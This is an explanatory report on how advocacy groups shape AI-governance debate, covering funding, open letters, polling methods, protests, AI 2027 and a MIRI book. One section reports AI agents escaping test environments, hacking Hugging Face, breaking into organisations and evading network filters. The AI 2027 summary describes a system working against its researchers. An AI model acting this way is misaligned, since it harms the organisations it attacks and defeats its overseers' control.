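# How advocacy organisations shape public debate on AI governance: methods and limits of persuasion

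## Who argues over AI rules, and how persuasion is measured

AI governance covers the laws, technical standards and company commitments that determine how firms may build, test and sell artificial intelligence. Argument about it spread from specialists to general politics after OpenAI, a San Francisco developer, released the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022. Colorado, California and New York have since passed AI laws. Congress had passed no comparable law by November 2026. That month, Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the president was encouraging the companies to police themselves, while a newly elected Democratic majority was stressing the need to regulate them.

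An advocacy organisation is any body that argues for a policy, publicly or privately, whether its money comes from donors, members or companies. The term covers street campaigners, think tanks and political committees with nine-figure budgets. Many of them report that they are winning people over. To judge such a report, a reader has to know who funds the organisation and exactly what it counted.

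### What the organisations want, and who pays

The most sweeping demand is for a halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive work. ControlAI, which campaigns in Britain and the United States, wants an international ban. Its staff base their case on existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. According to ControlAI's *About Us*, its American arm is a 501(c)(4), a non-profit that may campaign on issues and, within limits, in elections. Such groups usually do not have to name their donors.

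PauseAI US, a protest group, wants developers to stop building powerful AI systems until they know how to keep them safe. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) announced a $200,000 grant to the group in May. The institute is a non-profit that organised a well-known 2023 letter calling for a pause. Its wealth comes largely from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who gave it $665.8 million in cryptocurrency in 2021, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute*. The institute's reported income for 2023 was under $625,000, and Buterin's gift covered the rest of that year's costs.

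Other groups accept that AI development will continue and want mandatory safeguards, such as safety testing and disclosure. Public First Action, also a 501(c)(4), is one of them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave it $20 million and was its only disclosed donor when Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) appeared in April. The group then held more than $50 million, so at least $30 million had come from sources it had not named. Think tanks work on some of the same issues but are funded differently. Most of the funding described in *Conflict of Interest*, by the research institute GovAI, came from the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, and GovAI turned down donations from for-profit companies.

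A third set of organisations starts from harms that people already face. Public Citizen, a consumer group, asks the public for memberships, donations and bequests. The Heat Initiative works on child safety. These groups have become hard to distinguish from those campaigning against extinction risk. In November 2026 both sued five AI companies alongside the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit that warns about advanced systems. Swenson reported that they asked a California court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, and that their complaint cited both cyberattacks that had already happened and products that "could kill us all".

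Organisations on the other side want light federal rules. The largest is Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Space Daily named its backers as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the AI search company Perplexity. Leading the Future's offshoot, Build American AI, runs advertisements about legislation. Both groups favour national rules over state ones. The legal means is preemption, in which a federal law or rule overrides state laws on the same subject. Brockman's donations are his own, but Space War reported that OpenAI was also pushing to prevent states from passing their own AI laws, while Anthropic argued for tighter regulation.

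Money from AI firms and their leaders funds both sides of the debate over AI rules. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) put the total at over $180 million before the 2026 midterm elections, counting Anthropic and OpenAI together, and argued that such sums drown out ordinary voters. That criticism applies to both companies. The total is less useful as a guide to policy because it combines donations that partly offset each other.

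Humans in Control, which the researcher Vael Gates founded in January 2026, has tried to address this problem by accepting money from employees of the leading AI companies but not from their founders or top executives. The group wants an international agreement against building AI that people cannot control.

### Private access and public pressure

An organisation can talk to officials itself, or it can try to make officials hear from everyone else.

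Advocacy organisations try to influence policy privately through briefings, draft bills, expert testimony and jobs inside government or the AI companies. Campaigners call this the "inside game". Safety advocates put their money into this approach for a decade. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Industry uses the same methods on a far larger scale. According to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*, more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists in 2025 worked at least partly on AI.

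That count shows how much lobbying there is, but little about what anyone asked for. In *Feeling the Elephant*, Hillier examined lobbying disclosures on AI and found that firms use the word "safety" both for protecting children from harmful content and for making AI systems behave as their makers intend. Nearly all the filings he found on federal preemption concerned banks and other financial institutions.

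*Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, by the policy writer Anton Leicht, makes the fullest case for staying with private work. Leicht argues that useful rules depend on technical facts that keep changing. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a threshold of 10^25 operations of training computation, would have been campaigning for something unworkable by 2025. A small group of experts can change its request quickly, but supporters who joined a movement for its old request will feel betrayed. A movement also needs a visible measure of progress, and nobody can see whether the risk of extinction is falling. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths.

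Leicht expects two further kinds of damage. Stronger popular causes, such as job losses or dislike of technology companies, would take over the movement. Opponents would also trace its funding and call it astroturf, a manufactured imitation of grassroots opinion. Lawmakers would then discount sincere voters too. He would fund narrow groups that speak for a real constituency, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. His main evidence is that 99 senators voted in 2025 to reject a federal ban on state AI laws, a result he attributes to opposition that looked spontaneous. This is a single vote, and supporters of public campaigning could cite it too, because by Leicht's own account public feeling moved the senators.

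Advocates of public pressure point out that policy victories won in private have lasted poorly. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists several of these victories, naming President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute, and the testing and transparency duties in the European Union's AI Act. President Trump then rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its act. A new government can reverse policies adopted on expert advice without upsetting many voters.

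Humans in Control argues that political will is what is missing. It is recruiting volunteers in states that vote early in the 2028 presidential primaries, where candidates are still forming their positions and can expect questions at public events. Its organisers concede that grassroots pressure cannot produce an international agreement without diplomacy, policy development and technical work on verification.

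ControlAI combines the two routes by briefing lawmakers and advertising to the public in parallel. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Miotti, Amadori and Alfour argue that governments act on issues that require sacrifices when officials hear the same demand from many sources, including colleagues, family, the news, legislators and polls. Officials can ignore a demand from one small faction. Miotti and colleagues also insist on talking about extinction alone, because they think people who only vaguely dislike AI will settle for half-measures. Humans in Control instead talks about employment, scams and data centres alongside catastrophe. The two groups disagree over framing, the choice of which aspect of an issue to emphasise. ControlAI's evidence for its choice comes from more than 300 meetings with lawmakers, most of whom had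 never had extinction risk explained to them. The meetings don't show which framing works better, because there was no comparison group that heard a different pitch.

### Six outcomes that campaigns confuse

Attention is the easiest thing for advocacy organisations to buy and count. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that an episode of the YouTube programme SciShow sponsored by ControlAI drew 1.8 million views. A view means only that somebody started the video, so separate measurement is needed to find out whether viewers listened, agreed or remembered anything the next day.

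Belief is what people take to be true. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll of November 2026 thought AI would do society more harm than good. Support is the share of people who say they favour a policy when asked. A voter who expects harm from AI may still oppose a federal regulator because they trust it even less. Measured support also depends heavily on the wording of the question. The essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. Mentioning slower development makes the question tougher than most, but it also combines two subjects, so a respondent who was thinking only of stolen passwords counts towards the 80%.

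Salience is how important people think an issue is compared with other issues. Pollsters measure it by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country or to rank a list of issues. A lawmaker can safely disappoint 80% of voters on an issue that hardly any of them would rank first. A group can also raise an issue's salience while the public disapproves of the group. Insulate Britain, a climate group, blocked major roads, and the public disliked its tactics. But Transformer reports that researchers at Social Change Lab, which studies protest, credit the group with making home insulation a prominent issue.

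Mobilisation means getting people to act, whether by signing, writing, protesting or voting. These acts take very different amounts of effort, so a total that mixes online signatures with visits to a legislator's office is almost meaningless. Humans in Control sets itself a stricter test than turnout, which is whether volunteers stay, take on responsibility and build teams that carry on without close staff supervision. The organisation says it is too early to tell whether it has met that test.

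Policy also changes for reasons other than persuasion, including election results, court rulings, accidents and the legislative calendar. In the United States, a federal bill must pass the House and the Senate, where it usually needs 60 of 100 votes, and survive a possible presidential veto. Opponents need to win at only one of these stages. Groups that want light rules can therefore claim victory whenever no law passes, although in most years none would have passed anyway. Even if groups that want strict rules persuade many people, they may not get a law.

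### What each kind of study can prove

A poll measures public opinion at one moment. With 1,000 randomly chosen respondents, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way. A single poll cannot show what caused the answers.

A before-and-after survey measures change in public opinion. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that 72% of the public said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in its 2023 survey. A ten-point rise is too large to be chance in samples of a thousand or more. But people had also used chatbots and read the news in the two years between surveys, and campaigners can't separate the effects of that from their own. Anyone who ran advertisements during 2026 has the same problem, because hacking incidents and local disputes over data centres were already raising concern.

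A survey experiment avoids this trap by assigning people to groups at random. Suppose researchers recruit 2,000 people. Half read a message about AI risk, and the other half, the control group, read nothing or an unrelated text. Both groups have lived through the same news, and everyone then answers the same question. Say that 40% of the control group and 44% of the message group favour a new law. The effect is 44 − 40 = 4 percentage points, which is a 10% increase relative to the control group's level of support. This is a net figure. It could mean that 4 people in every hundred began to favour the law and nobody stopped favouring it, or that 10 began to favour it and 6 stopped.

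The coin tosses could, however, have put a few more natural supporters in the message group. How large such accidents tend to be depends on *n*, the number of people in each group, through the standard error of the difference:

√(0.40 × 0.60 / *n* + 0.44 × 0.56 / *n*)

A 95% confidence interval usually extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured effect. If a study were repeated many times with a correct method, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect.

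| People in each group | Measured effect | 95% range for the true effect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 points | −9.7 to +17.7 |
| 500 | 4 points | −2.1 to +10.1 |
| 1,000 | 4 points | −0.3 to +8.3 |
| 2,000 | 4 points | +0.9 to +7.1 |
| 5,000 | 4 points | +2.1 to +5.9 |

With 1,000 people in each group, the range still includes zero, so the researchers in the example cannot quite rule out chance. They also cannot conclude that the message failed, because an effect of 8 points would fit their data too. They would need about 2,400 people per group for a four-in-five chance of detecting a true effect of 4 points, and about 9,500 for an effect of 2 points. Testing many messages increases the risk of a false positive. If a team tests twenty messages that have no effect, it should expect about one to appear to have an effect in either direction. Campaigns often choose their wording with MaxDiff rankings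 or dial tests, which compare how appealing messages are. Without a control group, these methods cannot show whether the winning message changes anyone's mind.

Even a sound survey experiment measures only people's answers, usually minutes after they read something the researchers gave them. A field experiment randomly assigns who receives a message in ordinary life. Researchers might email a random half of legislators' offices and count how many reply or later speak on the subject. Many recipients will never open the email, which reduces the measured effect to the size a real campaign would get. But there are few legislators to study. Splitting all 535 members of Congress gives about 267 per group, and at that size the 4-point effect above would have a margin of error of more than 8 points. Legislators also talk to one another, so the message can reach the control group.

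Researchers studying policy change seldom have anything to randomise, so they rely on case studies, which closely reconstruct a single episode. The Insulate Britain finding comes from a case study. The group said its direct action had not achieved its goals, but afterwards more moderate organisations gained ground and policy changed. That sequence fits Social Change Lab's explanation, but it would also fit a government responding to energy bills, and researchers can't observe what would have happened without the roadblocks. A good case study can test rival explanations against records made before the outcome was known. For example, a staff member's note, written before a vote, that constituents' calls had changed a senator's mind is stronger evidence than a press release the campaign issues afterwards.

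## Calls for a pause: open letters and street protests

An open letter costs little and can reach officials and the public on the same day. Since 2023, four open letters about advanced AI have drawn wide coverage, and their signatories asked for very different things.

The first of the open letters, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), was dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. They also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research. The institute had counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May.

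Later that May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit whose funders include Open Philanthropy, published a one-sentence statement placing the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), though none of them had signed the call for a pause.

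The Future of Life Institute campaigned again in October 2025, demanding a prohibition on developing superintelligence. In *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems do AI research. CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* named the non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI as supporters, but did not name their funders.

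| Text | Length | Well-known signatories | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | about 600 words | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak | A halt of at least six months to training beyond GPT-4 |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | 22 words | Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei | Global priority for the risk, with no specific action |
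| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | 30 words | Hinton, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Prince Harry | A ban until scientists agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | about 150 words | Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao | US support for building the means to slow down later |

### How a list of names is meant to persuade

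Most readers cannot check a claim about how future AI systems will behave, so they judge it partly by who makes it. Hinton and Bengio are credible because they are the two most cited computer scientists and helped invent the technology. The employees who signed in 2026 were credible because they could see unreleased systems.

A politically varied list of signatories protects a demand from being dismissed as partisan. CyberScoop reported that the 2025 signatories included Bannon, a former chief strategist to President Trump; Rice, President Obama's national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Unlikely pairings also attract news coverage, and the Future of Life Institute advertised the pairing of Bannon and Rice in its own newsletter. A 2026 list of workers from rival companies had a similar effect. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic,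 DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the head of an AI watchdog group called such agreement striking because the industry is full of bitter rivalries.

The organisers also hoped to influence people who already agreed but kept quiet. The stated purpose of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is to make severe risks easier to talk about and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts worry about them. Shared belief is not enough for this, because every researcher in a department may be worried and still stay silent if each thinks they are alone. A public list lets them all see who else is worried. The Future of Life Institute gave the same purpose for its 2025 statement, and so did John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, when he signed in 2026.

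Open letters are short because every extra claim gives somebody a reason not to sign. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi credited the success of the 2026 letter to three choices of wording. The drafters asked for preparation instead of action, wrote "pace" where earlier campaigns had written "pause", and did not spell out the danger of extinction. Someone who opposed an immediate slowdown could still sign.

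Readers then have to work out what the signatories agreed on, and the signatories themselves sometimes disagree. One of them, writing in Asia Times, called the 2025 statement an unequivocal call for a global ban. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures, The Daily Beast reported.

Signature totals also have no natural denominator, because nobody records who declined. For the 2026 letter, the technologist Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi reproduced, made a rough calculation by dividing the signatures from each company by its headcount on LinkedIn. He got 9.8% for Anthropic (546 of 5,567), 3.3% for OpenAI (350 of 10,473) and 1.9% for Google and Google DeepMind (199 of 10,219). The headcounts include sales and office staff, so the share of researchers who signed was probably higher. The copy of the list that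 the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on launch day in *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 are anonymous. Anonymous signatories can't add their names to the letter's authority, but their anonymity suggests that signing felt risky to some employees.

Even the signature totals for the public petitions are uncertain. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signatories to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* at launch. The statement's site later showed 71,390, while a list of letters on the institute's main site appears to show 134,015. The two website counts may date from different months.

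### Objections and replies

Critics of the pause letter asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute replied that the amount of computation in a training run is a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to runs above a threshold. That is a workable rule, but neither the letter nor the reply gave a number, so a company could not have known whether its next model was covered. The institute also conceded that the work it wanted done during the six-month pause would take longer than six months.

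Others accused the institute of hype. They included researchers whose 2021 paper on language models is cited in the letter's first footnote, who objected that the letter exaggerated AI's powers and drew attention away from people AI already harms. The institute answered that it thought human-level AI was possible and nearer than many expected, but that it might be wrong. It also listed its work on present harms. Its answer on hype restated the disagreement, since the two sides differed over what AI would soon be able to do and neither could settle that in 2023.

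There was more evidence for the suspicion of commercial motives. The 2023 signatories included Emad Mostaque and Connor Leahy, whom Fortune (2023) identified as the chief executives of the AI companies Stability AI and Conjecture. Musk, an early donor to the institute, had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the date on the letter. A halt that applied only above GPT-4 would have let companies below that level keep catching up. The institute's staff argued that the leading labs would like a pause but kept going because of competition, which does not address what their rivals stood to gain. With the extinction statement, suspicion fell on the leading labs instead. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei could expect that warnings about how powerful their products were would impress investors, and that strict licensing rules would burden smaller competitors more than their own companies.

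The same interests existed in 2026, when many signatories probably owned shares in the companies they described as dangerous. That motive is a reason to give their signatures less weight as testimony, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Hinton, Bengio and Russell had given similar warnings without running a large AI company.

Organisers also had to show that the signatures were real. The pause letter leaked before its planned release, and people added false names to it. The institute tightened its checks and vouched for the names at the top. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety confirmed the signatories of its own statement by email or personal contact.

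Critics who want more drastic action have complained about weak wording. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants a halt to superintelligence research, went through the 2026 letter clause by clause. According to thezvi, Soares thought phrases such as "emerging risks" let the public think of hacking incidents while the signatories thought of human extinction. thezvi agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it as necessary to get so many signatures.

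### What followed the letters

No group of labs paused in 2023. That April, Altman told an audience at MIT that the letter lacked technical nuance and that OpenAI was not then training GPT-5. OpenAI was therefore, for a time, doing part of what the signatories wanted, but for its own reasons. The Decoder later judged that the letter made headlines but had no effect on the industry's pace.

In April 2023, a group of members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act published a reply to the letter. They shared some of its concerns, called parts of it alarmist and asked for a global summit. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read out the extinction statement in her annual address to the Parliament. Britain hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November. This timing makes it plausible that the letters helped put extinction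 risk on the agenda, but ChatGPT's success and Hinton's resignation from Google fell in the same months and may also have contributed. The Center for AI Safety's call to make reducing this risk a "global priority" is also too vague for anyone to tell when it has been met.

The 2025 statement made the clearest demand but had the fewest visible results. The Associated Press, Fox, the Guardian and the Washington Post all covered it, according to the institute, but companies continued to work towards superintelligence.

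In 2026 the companies answered the employees' petition within a day. OpenAI said the world might at some point need to pace AI development, and offered to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said it supported the petition. Elected officials were divided. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI laws urged the labs to work together on pacing frontier AI development. President Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy", according to Mediafax's *Liderii din domeniul tehnologiei solicită reglementarea inteligenței artificiale*, and House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to him. The employees had asked for tools rather than limits, so Trump did not quite refuse their request, but he did not support it either.

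Press coverage and official replies reveal little about ordinary people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) used worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025 to gauge public interest. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety released its statement, and then fell back. The Bletchley summit had little effect. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when news spread of a lawsuit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. The paper concludes that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public.

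Their data support a narrower conclusion. Google Trends scales every line on a chart so that the highest point equals 100, and does not report how many people searched. If searches for "AI suicide" reach 100 in one week and searches for "AI extinction" are a fiftieth as common, the second line stands at 2 and looks flat, whether it represents two hundred searches or two million. The results also depend on the phrase chosen, since someone who heard about the pause letter might have searched for "AI pause" or "Elon Musk letter", or simply read the article without searching. Even people who think the whole idea is absurd may search for it out of curiosity.

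Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search patterns are volatile and may not predict lasting mobilisation. They also describe interest in extinction as growing unevenly from a very low base, which is milder than their conclusion. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk and favours messages about jobs and children. The search data, which end before the 2025 statement, are better evidence of how quickly the 2023 news stories faded than of any failure to change minds.

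### Protest and the radical flank

PauseAI, which the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, campaigns for an international treaty to enforce a halt. Its members hold lawful demonstrations, hand out leaflets and write to legislators. Its American sister organisation, PauseAI US, receives money from the Future of Life Institute, so the same organisation backs two of the letters and some of the protests.

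The protest crowds have been small. *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*, in Time magazine, described protests in 13 countries in May 2024, with about 20 people in London. Around 60 gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025 and staged a mock trial of the company for releasing a model without the safety report they said it had promised. Two months later, 60 British lawmakers signed a PauseAI letter making the same accusation, which Google disputed. That is more support than the turnout would suggest, and it came from combining a specific complaint with ordinary lobbying.

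Other protesters have gone further. Members of Stop AI have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and police have arrested several of them. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in the same city, while Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet did so outside Google DeepMind in London. The hunger strikes drew press attention, but neither company agreed to stop developing AI.

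Sociologists call the extreme wing of a movement its radical flank. It could help moderates by making a group that asks for safety tests look reasonable next to people who blockade a building, or hurt them by leading the public to decide that everyone who worries about AI is a fanatic.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online survey experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and one about climate. Participants read about a moderate faction, always described the same way, and a second faction of the same movement. The researchers varied whether the second faction had a radical agenda and whether it used radical tactics such as destroying property or violence. When it used radical tactics, participants saw the moderates as less radical, identified with them more and supported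 them more. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect.

That last result counts against a common argument in AI campaigning, that somebody has to demand a total ban so that a testing law looks like a compromise. PauseAI makes a far-reaching demand but acts lawfully, which is the combination that did not help. Stop AI's blockades are closer to the condition that did help, although they are much milder than violence.

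Radical tactics can also reduce support. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff ran six experiments in which participants supported a movement less when its members blocked highways or vandalised property. In five of the six, participants also supported the underlying cause less. The two papers are compatible, since a radical group can lose support while a moderate one gains it, but neither shows whether the cause benefits overall.

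Field evidence is closer to real life than laboratory evidence, but weaker at showing cause. Ostarek, Simpson, Rogers and Ozden surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted the M25 motorway in November 2022. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. The researchers did not randomly assign who heard about the disruption, so something else may have caused both changes. Friends of the Earth was also already a household name, whereas no moderate AI group is, and someone who knows of only one AI campaign has no other to compare it with.

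One signatory of the 2026 letter, an OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy, said he was not in favour of stopping, and called this the first letter of its sort that he found "meaningfully reasonable". Earlier demands for a ban may have made the letter's request look modest by comparison, though the request was modest anyway, and he might have signed it even if nobody had ever asked for a ban.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026

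On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The employees' letter appeared a week after the disclosure. thezvi was already discussing Altman's remark the day after the letter appeared, so the letter had hardly any time to cause the pause. The letter also contained no request for a pause, and the policy researcher Peter Wildeford told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to didn't want one.

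OpenAI gave more detail in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). It stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for models it meant to release, and resumed after two weeks. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic had found that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it reported that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI announced another, broader pause in September. The Press Trust of India attributed this pause to an agent that had evaded network filters, while the Associated Press attributed it to agents that had probed government websites.

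In each case, a company reacted to its own security failure and chose which work to stop and when to restart. The signatories of the 2023 open letter had wanted all developers to stop together for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify.

Three years of letters may have had a less direct influence, by making it easier for an executive to announce a pause without looking weak. Altman said after the breach that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", which is close to the employees' wording. But the employees may have been repeating their employers' position as much as changing it, because the idea had been circulating inside the companies before their letter. In June, Anthropic had written that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (quoted in BizPac Review's *Anthropic calls for slowdown in global AI development*,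 2026). Gizmodo reported the same month that OpenAI had joined Anthropic in calling for an international AI watchdog.

Several signatories also led AI companies or their research. Pachocki and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, directed the research that the company paused, and Amodei runs Anthropic. Any evidence that outside campaigners influenced them would be in messages and minutes from the days after each breach, which would show whether anyone cited public pressure or only the need to fix the security hole.

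## A scenario and a book: AI 2027 and If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

A 22-word statement can tell people that experts are worried about AI, but not why. Two works from 2025 gave the reasons at length. *AI 2027*, published online in April, is a forecast written as a story. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book published in September, argues for a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence. A long argument takes hours to read, and most people who finish it were already interested, so it is hard to distinguish those it persuaded from those who already agreed.

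### AI 2027: a forecast with dates

The AI Futures Project, a small Californian non-profit funded by donations and grants, produced *AI 2027*. Its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work on AI governance at OpenAI. He wrote the scenario with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who reworked the draft to make it readable.

The story opens in mid-2025 with clumsy AI assistants and moves forward almost month by month. OpenBrain, an invented American company, uses each of its models to speed up research on the next. Chinese spies steal one of the models early in 2027. That autumn OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest system is working against them, a whistleblower goes to the press, and a small committee has to decide whether to carry on. Readers choose between two endings. In one the committee races ahead and AI wipes out humanity in 2030. In the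 other it slows down and humans keep control, but that control belongs to a very small group.

Dates make a vague fear easier to argue with, because a sceptic has to say in which month the story goes wrong and everyone can check later. But each added event makes the whole sequence less likely, while the detail makes it feel more likely, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Dates also become outdated. Kokotajlo's own central estimate was already later than 2027 when the scenario appeared, and by the end of 2025 he was saying "around 2030". Anyone who remembers only the title will still judge the authors by what happens in 2027.

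*AI 2027* described its aim as accuracy. Its authors wanted to start a broad conversation, offered prizes for rival scenarios, and recommended neither ending. By that standard, a detailed rebuttal from a reader counts as a success, whereas *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* needed readers to agree with it.

### How a research institute turned to public argument

The book came from a change of plan at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian non-profit where both authors work. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the institute in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because he believed that greater intelligence would lead to greater morality. He dropped that belief, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, the problem of making such a system pursue what people want. Its last big research push began in 2017, and in 2020 Nate Soares,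 now its president, wrote that it had "largely failed".

In January 2024 MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. The staff had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and had found outsiders more receptive than they expected. An article by Yudkowsky in *Time* had been the magazine's most-visited page for a week, and the Senate majority leader had opened a forum by asking guests for their probability of doom. Bourgon still thought policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but more likely to do so than any other plan.

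His colleague Lisa Thiergart disagreed in a footnote. She thought that MIRI's greatest strength was research, and that technical arguments aimed at government scientists, regulators and AI companies were scarcer than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI said it now hoped governments would agree to stop frontier AI development "for a very long time". The following month Gretta Duleba, then its communications manager, explained how MIRI would pursue this. Its main audience was policymakers, whom she expected to dilute any law unless they truly believed that misaligned AI would kill everyone, including their own children. MIRI would also address their advisers, particularly those with a background in national security, and it would address the general public because elected officials want to please voters. She planned a short book for general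 readers, a detailed online reference to accompany it, and interviews that would lead people to both. The team would not organise protests, and it was not trying to make Yudkowsky more famous, though a book under his name was likely to do so.

The writing went slowly. Howe writes in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* that the senior staff knew the ways clever technical people misread the argument, while the new writers had taught ordinary audiences, and each group doubted that the other's approach would work. One writer tried rapid message tests, and Duleba held long conversations with people who knew varying amounts about the subject. Howe gave no figures from either and called the results hypotheses that still needed testing.

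### The book and its reach

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, starts with how companies make AI. Engineers grow a modern system by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs look right, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so they cannot choose what it ends up wanting. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that its wants would differ from ours in ways nobody intended, that a much more intelligent system would get its way, and that people would have no second attempt. The middle of the book is a story about a fictional AI called Sable, so the book, like *AI 2027*, relies partly on a scenario. It then calls for an international treaty that would put even small clusters of advanced chips under supervision. MIRI published a draft treaty alongside the book.

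The book was an instant New York Times bestseller. According to the forum post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, it reached number 7 among non-fiction titles in print and e-book combined and number 8 in hardcover. A commenter there noted how few Amazon reviews the book had and asked what the ranking meant. The list ranks books against others sold that week and doesn't show how many copies were sold. MIRI had told its followers that advance orders were "exceptionally helpful", and the post credits the ranking partly to hard work by a community that was already convinced. MIRI (2025) reported that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it brought in.

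Yudkowsky and Soares gave interviews to CNN, ABC, NPR, CBS and the Ezra Klein Show, among others, and MIRI put their combined audience in the millions. Ben Bernanke, Steve Bannon and Whoopi Goldberg praised the book, and MIRI reported this in its newsletter. *AI 2027* reached a more powerful reader, Vice President JD Vance, who told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had read it. He did not say that it had changed his mind, and the Trump administration has continued to resist limits on AI.

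MIRI has weaker evidence that the book influenced people than that it reached them. Its staff said that strangers and friends had become more aware of the danger, that meetings with policymakers had grown more productive, and that several members of Congress had told them the book affected their thinking. But people often compliment authors they meet, and awareness of AI was rising anyway. MIRI acknowledged that it was too early to be confident. When the book came out, MIRI was still looking for someone to measure which of its arguments worked.

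MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025. It relies mainly on donations, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-making body, offered to match the first $1.6 million of that winter's appeal. Donors gave just over $1.8 million, enough to secure the full match, but MIRI still fell well short of its $6 million target. It later thanked several large donors, one of them anonymous, in *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*.

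### What a minute of attention costs

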